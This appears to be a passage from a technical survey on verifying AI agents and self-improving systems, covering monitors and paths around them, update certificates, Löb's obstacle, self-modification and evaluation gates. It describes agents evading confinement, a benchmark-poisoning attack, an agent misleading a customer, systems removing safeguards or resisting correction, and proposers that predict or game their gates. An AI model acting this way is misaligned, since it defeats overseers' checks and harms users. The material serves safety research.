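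### Harm through permitted actions

A customer logs in and asks whether she can return a broken kettle. The agent opens her order and tells her that the return period is over, although she has ten days left, so she gives up. The trace breaks no rule, because the agent authenticated the customer, read only her data and sent its message through the proper channel.

Agent-C checks tool calls but not the wording of replies. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness and deception, because their policies cover only actions, the arguments of those actions and the recorded state of the system. A monitor could act in time, since the harm happens when the agent sends the message, but it can't determine from the record whether an arbitrary sentence will mislead.

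Developers can make part of this problem solvable by a monitor if they limit the agent to prewritten replies. For example, if the agent chooses "You can return this item until [date]" and the software fills in the date from the order, the date will match the record. The agent can still choose an unhelpful reply, and it cannot answer questions that the developers did not foresee. If developers allow free text instead, they have to rely on human review or a fallible judge.

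Because of this limit, Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% and 22.1% of the recorded runs on the two benchmarks they used. Those runs required someone or something to interpret content, as when an agent makes a harmful change to code that it has permission to edit.

### Paths around the monitor

A monitor on an agent's email tool guarantees nothing about email if the agent can also write a program that opens its own network connection. The agent could break the rules through that connection, and the monitor's record would still show no violation. Moon and Varshney's theorem therefore assumes what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface.

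The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began when an OpenAI agent got around its confinement, as Cameron reports in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026).

Engineers can make bypasses less likely by giving the monitor the only copy of the payment password and running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct access to files or the network. The guarantee then depends on the sandbox, which engineers usually audit but do not prove correct. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

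Tether blocks some kinds of activity that it cannot yet track, such as programs that keep running in the background. This is safer than allowing them, but it also stops legitimate work. Sistla and colleagues had a language model try to defeat Tether, and 40% of its attempts succeeded in the first round. The gaps were in the component that observes what commands do, which the Lean proofs do not cover. After two rounds of fixes, no attempt succeeded.

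Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of actions that pass through the interface, but effect exclusivity may weaken, because a more capable model is more likely to find a path around the interface that the engineers missed. Whether the model looks for one depends on its alignment.

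## Proofs that must survive a change to the model

Developers often change a model after verifying it. They fine-tune it on new data, compress it to run on cheaper chips, or attach an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. A proof that depends on the weights covers only the weights in the proof, so each of these changes leaves the new model without a certificate. (Monitors such as Agent-C are an exception because their proofs don't involve the weights.)

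An update to a model can invalidate a guarantee without anyone noticing. The valve controller's score, 3a − 2b + 1, provably stays positive when noise moves each reading by up to 0.3 from its true value of 1. Suppose an update lowers the first weight from 3 to 2.2. The score at the true readings is still positive, at 1.2, so an ordinary test passes. But if noise lowers a to 0.7 and raises b to 1.3, the score is 1.54 − 2.6 + 1 = −0.06, and the valve opens.

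### How far an update spreads

Regulators have started to accept updates that a developer declares in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts some of them from a new assessment, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future changes in a plan. Both rules are based on the assumption that an update changes only what the developer declared. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested this assumption on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly with 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. When they trained adapters for one subject or one policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared scope. Average accuracy did not reveal the changes outside it. For example, one medical update raised accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 points while changing 9.9% of the answers there.

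They propose a statistical certificate for such updates. Before training, the developer commits to the update's scope by publishing a hash of it. Afterwards, an auditor runs the old and new models on ordinary traffic outside that scope and counts how often their decisions differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the auditor fixes the sample size beforehand, 59 decisions without a difference are enough to certify that the models differ on at most 5% of such traffic, with a 5% chance of error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A method that lets the auditor check after every sample and stop at any time requires 158.

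Ordinary updates mostly failed this test. Updates passed, with a few hundred to a few thousand samples, when the training also pushed the model to keep its old decisions on unlabelled prompts. No update passed for open-ended chat, where grouping the prompts into different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model was unchanged. The certificate also gives little protection against a backdoor, because a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary traffic falls well within a 5% allowance.

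### Reusing parts of the old proof

A developer can verify the changed network from scratch, but can often reuse much of the work from the old proof. Branch-and-bound verifiers split a problem into cases until their bounds settle each one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that saves these cases and starts from them when the weights change. In the paper's worked example, the first proof computed bounds nine times, once for each of the five final cases and once for each of the four larger cases that had to be split. Starting from the final cases takes five computations, or three if the verifier also drops the splits that helped least.

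Their tool, IVAN, recomputes every bound with the new weights, so a bad choice of cases wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. The average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the bounds on all earlier layers remain valid, and *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) gives a method for verifying such updates.

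IVAN needs the old and new networks to have the same structure. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) also covers pruning, which removes connections. It saves small sets of neuron states from the old proof that together rule out a violation. For example, if the old proof found that no violation can occur while a certain neuron is off, the verifier checks whether this still holds in the new network. If it does, the verifier skips every case with that neuron off. Compared with a basic solver that Li and Li wrote, verification was on average 14.1 times faster for ACAS Xu networks with rounded weights and 9.2 times faster for small pruned digit classifiers. On three of the 32 problems with pruned networks, the method did much worse than starting from scratch, because the old proofs could not guide the search.

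For randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, give a formula for the radius that remains after a change. Let ζ be an upper limit on how often the old and new classifiers disagree on noisy copies of an input. If the old classifier gave answer A on a share of at least pA, the new one gives it on at least pA − ζ, so the certified radius is at least

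σΦ⁻¹(pA − ζ).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.61. The method saves time because estimating a share close to zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near a half. For ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, rounding the weights to 8 bits gave an average ζ of 0.006. Certification was up to 4.1 times faster.

All these methods work best when the new network behaves almost like the old one. Compression aims for this, but people fine-tune a model to change its behavior.

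### Certifying a region of weights in advance

A developer can instead prove the property for many possible weights before choosing an update. Take the valve controller again, and let each of its three numbers, 3, −2 and 1, move by up to r. The lowest score now occurs when all three numbers fall by r while noise makes a = 0.7 and b = 1.3:

0.7(3 − r) − 1.3(2 + r) + (1 − r) = 0.5 − 3r.

The score stays positive if r is below one-sixth, so any update that moves each number by at most 0.16 keeps the guarantee without another verification. If training changes the first weight to 2.7, the developer can move it back to 2.84, the nearest permitted value. The region contains only safe weights, but it leaves out some safe ones, including 2.7 in this case, which would have given a lowest score of 0.29.

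*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes such regions for neural networks. The method gives every weight a range, passes the ranges through the network as in interval propagation, and widens them as far as it can while keeping the required accuracy on the old task. It fixes the region first and forces every later update into it, whatever data or algorithm produced the update, whereas Abstract Gradient Training bounds the weights that poisoned training could reach. To preserve accuracy on several old tasks, the developer uses the overlap of their regions.

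The accuracy guarantee is statistical because it comes from a sample of test examples. With 10,000 examples and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guarantee is wrong, the standard correction lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 1.9 points. The correction is valid only if the developer did not use the same examples to choose the region.

In the experiments, the method covered a small network for handwritten digits, the last layer of ResNet18 (an image classifier), and single-layer classifiers that read the embeddings of large language models. The language models stayed fixed. Intervals widen as they pass through a network, so in a deep network the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. A large region also isn't necessarily useful. In a test with digits, a region chosen only for its size allowed 20% accuracy on the new task. When the researchers used examples from the new task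 to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73% on average.

Verifying a range of weights is also harder in theory than verifying a range of inputs, because weights in different layers multiply one another. With one neuron per layer, for instance, the output of two layers is w₂ × w₁ × x, which contains a product of two unknowns when the weights vary instead of the input. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that for ReLU networks, checking a range of weights is as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Computer scientists believe this is harder than checking a range of inputs. In networks without ReLUs, checking a range of inputs is easy, but finding out whether some permitted setting of the weights causes a violation is still hard, even for very small ranges. Sound methods can still succeed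 on particular networks, but they will fail to prove that some safe regions are safe.

Proofs can cover larger models if only a few weights may change. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) allowed 27,550 weights in the output layer of the language model OLMoE-1B-7B to change sign, about four in every million of its roughly seven billion weights. They chose weights whose combined effect is too small to close the gap between the model's preferred token and any other, which covers all 2²⁷⁵⁵⁰ combinations without testing each one. According to a test with 8,192 passages, the chance that any permitted combination alters a prediction on new text is at most 0.26%. The guarantee preserves the model's predictions, including any harmful ones.

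An outsider may also want to check an update without seeing the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a declared limit on its size, its rank or the number of weights it changed. For GPT-2, the proof is 1.7 megabytes and takes about a hundredth of a second to check. These proofs cover only the change to the weights, not how the model behaves.

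### A machine that proves its own rewrites

People chose all the updates above, but some newer agents choose their own. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that involved self-signed security certificates. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip the check that a web connection is secure. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

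One way to prevent this is to require a proof before every change. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a design that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with four components:

- **A problem solver**, such as an ordinary learning algorithm, which acts in the world from the start.
- **A utility function**, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.
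- **Axioms** that describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what rewards and costs follow from events, what is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial program.
- **A proof searcher**, which generates candidate rewrites and proofs.

The proof searcher looks for a proof that switching to the new program now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine switches. The utility function takes computing time into account, so time spent searching also lowers utility.

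The optimality theorem follows from how the machine values "leaving the code as it is". Suppose the current program would earn 100 over the rest of the machine's lifetime and a candidate rewrite would earn 110. If the unchanged machine would soon find a better rewrite and earn 125 in total, after accounting for the time spent searching, then leaving the code alone has a value of 125, and the machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better. Any rewrite it adopts therefore has a higher value than waiting for a later one. Schmidhuber calls this globally optimal because the machine does not accept a small gain that prevents a larger one.

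The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because the machine cannot adopt an improvement unless it can prove the improvement's value from its axioms with the time and memory it has. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are true. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is worth making. The machine preserves only the pursuit of its utility function, so it may remove any safeguard, including the proof searcher, if it can prove that doing so raises utility.

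In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) think the main practical difficulty is getting an adequate model and a proof for complex learning systems, and they replace the proof with a statistical test.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

A rewrite that only makes a sorting routine faster is comparatively easy to reason about, but the reasoning is harder when the new version will act on proofs the old version has never seen. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this case with a simple kind of agent that reasons in a formal theory T, such as ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world. The agent takes an action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G", where G is its goal, for example that nobody gets hurt.

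The agent now considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can't check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would be no more capable than the agent. It needs a general argument, such as this one:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
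3. So whatever the successor does, G holds.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step is the problem. Write □φ for "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ of the form "if b, then G". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, a theory can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. The theorem holds for any theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. Its proof uses a self-referring sentence ψ, which states "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then:

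1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T also proves that T proves ψ, because a proof is something T can check.
2. From ψ and "T proves ψ", T derives φ. So if T proves ψ, then T proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □ψ → □φ.
3. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is exactly what ψ states. So T has proved ψ.
5. T can verify that proof, so it proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

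If T proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would therefore prove every φ, including 0 = 1. By the theorem, the agent can use T to trust the successor's proof about an action b only if T can already prove "if b, then G", so the agent must still check each action individually. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. An agent *tiles* if it can approve successors of its own kind, which approve further successors in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the obstacle as the inability to trust successors in this way.

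If everything T proves is true, then every action of the successor satisfies G, so the obstacle doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. A person who trusts T can see this from outside T, but an agent that reasons inside T cannot reach the conclusion. The agent fails to approve even a successor that demands proofs as strictly as the agent itself does, so the obstacle doesn't come from safe programs that lack a proof.

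### A chain of weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not prevent an agent from trusting proofs in a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because its axioms let it infer φ from the fact that T₂ proves φ. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀.

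The last agent in this line can't approve any successor of its own kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ allows 100 replacements, but someone has to choose that number in advance, and each new agent can prove less than the one before, although replacements are usually meant to be more capable. If the first agent used a theory that let it trust every Tₙ, it could postpone the choice of n. Its successor would still use some particular Tₙ, and the line would end after n further replacements.

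In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of such trust in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. Their implementation allows the step from "φ has a proof" to φ, but they had to assume that a very large infinite set exists, which HOL4's logic cannot prove. To extend the method to systems that replace themselves, they had to assume an endless series of such sets.

### Too little trust and too much

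Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2014) showed that agents can also trust their successors too much, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. They considered a design in which a complex, untrusted component suggests actions with proofs and a small verifier accepts or rejects them. Suppose the goal is that someone eventually presses a button, no matter when. An agent that fully trusts its successor can argue that the successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so the goal is safe even if the agent does nothing today. The agent therefore doesn't press the button, its successor reasons the same way about the next one, and nobody ever presses it. Each agent has proved a false statement, so the theory that allowed this much trust was unsound.

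Fallenstein and Soares found partial solutions but no design that removes both problems in general. In later work they acknowledged that real agents are unlikely to base all their decisions on formal proofs. They defended the model because, unlike standard decision theory, it captures an agent's need to judge a smarter successor by general properties, without predicting its actions. The obstacle from Löb's theorem appears when a system must approve a replacement for the part that does the reasoning. Engineers rarely run into it when they prove facts about programs, because people do the proving and the checker stays fixed.

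Another response is to give up certainty. Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities P to all statements can know its own values almost exactly. For any statement φ and any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This avoids the usual contradictions by leaving a little room for error. Take a sentence L that states "P(L) is less than 0.5". If P(L) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(L) is below 0.5. That statement is L, so P(L) would have to be 1. If P(L) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to L being false, so P(L) would have to be 0. The same argument rules out every value except 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P(L) lying within any interval around 0.5, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but only probability 0.5 to P(L) being slightly below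 0.5.

The proof shows that such a P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, so no agent can use it directly. Fallenstein later showed that a version of the procrastination paradox also occurs in this setting.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. Its defining condition is that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, if the method kept pricing a series of provable statements at 0.6, a program that recognised the pattern could buy them all and profit each time, so the prices must eventually rise towards 1.

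One consequence is a form of self-trust. If the method learns that its future self will give a statement a probability above 0.9, its present probability for that statement becomes about 0.9 or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because the trust is approximate and falls short of certainty.

However, the result holds only in the limit. It gives no useful bound on how long the method takes to become reliable, and it allows any finite number of serious mistakes along the way. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. Finally, the result covers an algorithm's trust in its own later beliefs, whereas an agent that designs a successor needs to trust the actions of a different program. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski addresses trust in actions and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. He uses versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows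 the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. He also notes that an agent can remove its safeguards indirectly, by manipulating people.

### Whether an agent would want to keep its goals

Even if an agent could prove everything it needed, it might not want its successor to have the same goals. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2016) studied this question for perfectly rational agents, which need no proofs because they always choose the best option. Suppose a delivery robot gets one point for each day on which all its parcels arrive, and expects this on six of the next ten days. It can also press a button that rewrites its utility function to award a point every day, whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents by how they evaluate such a change:

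| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its current function, without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current function, foreseeing that it will stop delivering | 0 | 6 |

The hedonistic robot presses the button, and the ignorant robot is indifferent and may press it by accident. Only the realistic robot has a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means the agent does as well by its original goals as it would without the ability. Even if those goals are wrong, the agent has the same reason to keep them and to resist developers who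 try to correct them.

Real systems are not perfectly rational. Jakub Tětek and colleagues (2020) asked what happens to the result when an agent sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices, has values that differ slightly from human values, has an inaccurate model of the world, or discounts the future at the wrong rate. The harm from suboptimal choices can grow exponentially over time, while the harm from the other three flaws doesn't grow.

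The reason is discounting. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per step and values each step at 90% of the one before, so its whole future is worth 10 points. It accepts any option within 0.1 points of the best. A modification that would stop it earning anything from step 44 onwards lowers the value of its future today by only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.097 points, so the agent may accept it. At step 44, the loss is the full 10 points. If the same agent could not modify itself, it would choose again at every step, and its errors would never lose it more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or 1 point, of the value still ahead. The 10-point loss is a worst case, because such a modification has to be available and the agent has to choose it over better options. But an attacker who can suggest modifications could look for ones that do their damage late.

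## Gates that accept or reject each self-modification

A self-improving system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, such as a code patch, a new prompt or retrained weights, and a gate decides whether each change takes effect. If the gate accepts, the new version makes the next proposal. A Gödel machine's gate searches for a proof, and the search may never end. Most gates in use are test suites, language models that review changes, or reward models (networks trained to score outputs), all of which always reach a decision.

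Moser and colleagues treat each version of the system as a program. J(p) is the true quality of program p, which may be impossible to compute. V(p, q) is 1 if the gate accepts replacing p with q and 0 if it rejects the change. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, so that V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts every real improvement.

### A program that is good only if rejected

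Their main theorem is that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both sound and complete. A very simple measure of quality is enough to prove it. Let J be 1 for a program that stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and let J be 0 for every other program. The current program p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
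3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

In step 1, q needs its own code. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version, so such a q exists.

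The same proof works for any measure of quality that depends only on what a program does, as long as some achievable behaviour is better than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof constructs the candidate that defeats the gate, and this candidate is an extreme version of an agent that has learned to predict its evaluator.

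The theorem also rules out randomized gates that err with probability at most one third, because another program could simulate every possible sequence of coin flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would always be right, which the theorem shows is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from past verdicts. The theorem does not limit gates that consult a person, because a person is not a program.

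### What a conservative gate gives up

One objection is that a safe gate doesn't need to accept every improvement. Moser and colleagues agree that only the combination is impossible. For example, a gate could accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement. This gate always stops, because checking a finished proof takes finite time, and it is sound if the proof system is sound.

A gate that accepts only provable improvements must miss infinitely many real ones. A program can list all provable improvements by going through all possible proofs. If that list missed only finitely many real improvements, a program could add them and list every real improvement. No program can do this, because a program q improves on a program p only if p never outputs 1, and p may run forever without anyone being able to prove it.

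The objection succeeds for safety, but the gate will miss some improvements. The theorem doesn't determine how serious that loss is, since a gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still accept most of the ones engineers care about. It does rule out a fully automatic gate that never makes a mistake and never holds up useful work.

### Testing with a time limit

Real gates stop a test after a fixed time. If the score counts only answers that arrive within T steps, and the number of candidates is limited, a gate can run every candidate and pick one that scores higher. This gate is sound, and it finds an improvement whenever the candidates include one. The self-referential candidate no longer defeats the gate, because it would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate tests candidates for up to T steps each, so running it takes more than T steps, and the candidate runs out of time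 and scores zero.

However, this guarantee covers the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every step. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | All tasks solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
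| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. Only the gain changes the gate's measured score, because the broken task was slow and already counted as a failure. In general, a chain of k such updates on 2k tasks raises the measured score from zero to k and halves the true score, without any deception or self-reference.

A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasional re-evaluation with a larger budget. They do not answer how far the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

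### Finite risk and unlimited progress

A gate that sometimes errs may still be acceptable if its errors become rare enough. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether the total risk of an endless run can stay finite while the number of accepted improvements grows without limit. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. The two conditions are

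Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞.

Scrivens counts every safe change as useful, whether or not it makes the system better.

The first condition guarantees only a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens calls a system that meets it "almost surely safe", but in probability theory that means safe with probability 1. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the gate accepts the nth with probability 1/(n + 1)², independently of the others. These probabilities add up to a total risk of about 0.64, and the chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change is one half. The gate will almost surely make only finitely many errors, but even one could cause a disaster.

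Scrivens then considers classifier gates, which measure some features of each change and decide from those. The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe changes can produce with positive probability, unsafe changes can too. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, P⁻ the distribution of features among unsafe changes, and L(x) how many times more likely the value x is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Then

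TPR = ∫_A L dP⁻.

Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any α > 1

TPR ≤ (∫ L^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × δ^((α−1)/α).

The first factor does not depend on the gate. If it is finite, a gate that pushes δ towards zero must also accept fewer and fewer safe changes.

For example, suppose the features amount to a single score, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. The distance between the means in standard deviations, which Scrivens calls the separation, is then 1. With α = 3, the bound is TPR ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3). If δₙ = 1/n², then TPRₙ is at most 2.72/n^(4/3), and these bounds add up to less than 10. Even if every proposal in an endless run were safe, the gate would accept fewer than ten on average.

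This argument applies when the risk falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Some slower schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), also have a finite total, and Scrivens notes that a classifier may then be able to meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the two distributions stay the same throughout the run. A version for changing distributions requires the risk to fall faster.

### Eighty-seven changes in a million

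For a run of limited length, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier gate can achieve, whatever the schedule. With N proposals and a total risk budget B, the best gate takes the same risk, B/N, at every step and accepts a change if its score exceeds a threshold. In the example with normal distributions, the sum of its true positive rates is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + separation),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used in randomized smoothing.

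If a risk budget of 1 is spread evenly over a million steps, the gate may accept an unsafe change with a probability of one in a million at each step. This puts the threshold 4.753 standard deviations above the mean score of unsafe changes. With a separation of 1, the threshold is 3.753 standard deviations above the mean score of safe changes, and a safe change exceeds it with probability 0.0000872. The gate would therefore accept about 87 changes if all million proposals were safe. A budget of 1 is not strict, because if all the proposals were unsafe, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

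Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proofs. This second figure is an assumption, since it presupposes that the gate accepts half of all safe changes at every step. The figure for classifiers also depends heavily on the separation, as the same formula shows:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
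| 5 | about 597,000 |

Scrivens reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 in three physical systems, and separations this small would make classifiers almost useless. At a separation of 5, however, a classifier would accept more self-modifications than the proof-based gate.

Developers can sometimes increase the separation by measuring each change repeatedly. If safe and unsafe changes overlap only because the measurements are noisy, averaging 25 independent measurements of each change cuts the noise to a fifth and raises the separation from 1 to 5, but takes 25 times as much testing. More measurements won't help if the features don't distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones.

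### A ball of safe weights

The proof-based gate uses the same Lipschitz argument as for changed inputs, but applies it to changed weights. If the starting weights are safe by a margin m, and K is the Lipschitz constant, all weights within m/K of the starting weights are safe too. The gate accepts only changes that keep the weights within this distance, so it never accepts an unsafe one.

The rule "accept if the distance is below m/K" is also a classifier, with distance as its only feature. Scrivens's theorem doesn't apply to it because no unsafe change lies inside the ball, so the overlap assumption fails for this feature. The theorem therefore doesn't show that classifiers as such are inferior. The important difference is whether someone has proved that a region contains only safe changes.

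Scrivens tested such a gate on GPT-2 with an adapter of 147,456 weights. A change counted as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 test changes inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The reported acceptance rate of 0.352 is the 50 changes inside the ball divided by all 142 safe changes. It therefore depends on how many test changes Scrivens placed inside and outside the ball, and does not estimate the share of real updates the gate would accept.

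The claim that this gate never errs also depends on the constant K. Scrivens estimated K by moving the weights in 100 random directions and multiplying the result by a safety factor of five. This estimate gave a radius of about 97, which Scrivens cut to 2.53, half the length of the adapter's weight vector. The eight unsafe changes were more than 1.5 times this reduced radius away. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimated K is too small to be a valid bound.

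Scrivens has proved constants for systems with up to 17,408 weights, and these constants do not need that condition. For a network with GPT-2's dimensions, bounds from a general formula allow only about 3.5 training steps before someone has to prove that the new weights are safe and draw a new ball around them. The figure of 500,000 accepted changes is based on the assumption that this process keeps working for a million steps.

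### Spreading an error allowance over a run

Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a proved region by testing each change statistically. Their Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement to a chosen δ, such as 5%. The kth test may err with probability at most

δ / (k(k + 1)),

which for δ = 5% gives 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances add up to exactly 5% over an endless run. The probability of at least one error cannot exceed their sum, so the chance of never erring is at least 95%. Scrivens's condition of finite total risk provides no such figure.

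A test of this kind works like a series of bets. The developer freezes the candidate, draws fresh examples and starts with a stake of 1. In a simple version, the stake grows by half whenever only the candidate gets an example right, and shrinks by half whenever only the current system does. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The first test requires a stake of 40, which takes ten wins in a row. The tenth requires a stake of 2,200, which takes 19.

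In one experiment the system had to choose how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals for each acceptance rule.

| Rule | Runs that accepted a change with no improvement | Integrals solved at the end | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
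| Screening, then a test with a shared allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

It was clearly worth confirming each change here, although doing so took about nine times as many comparisons. Sharing one allowance over the whole run brought no further benefit.

In a second simulation, the shared allowance reduced the proportion of runs with an error from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved accepting changes with no effect, rather than harmful ones. When the available improvements were small, the machine accepted only 0.32 useful changes per run under the shared allowance, compared with 1.30 under separate tests. By the tenth test, a small improvement had a 4.6% chance of passing, compared with 28.7% under a fixed 5% limit.

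Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier in this way. The gate accepted a version trained with a lower learning rate because, in 25,000 comparisons, the new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times. It rejected the next candidate, which had scored 0.4 points higher during development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405. The 2025 version of the paper reported longer training runs, which the revised version treats as exploratory because the recorded evidence does not show that the changes accepted in those runs passed a valid test.

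The stricter tests can eventually halt progress. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the machine almost surely accepts only finitely many changes. Larger tests can delay or avoid this. By their formula, detecting an improvement of a given size with 90% probability takes only about four times as many comparisons at the millionth test as at the first. The size of the improvement matters more, since halving it quadruples the evidence needed.

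The guarantee also requires that no self-modification can alter the test, its data or the record of the allowance, so the machine can modify almost everything except its own gate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses a much looser gate with no formal guarantee. The system is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A new version enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system then picks a version from the archive to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.

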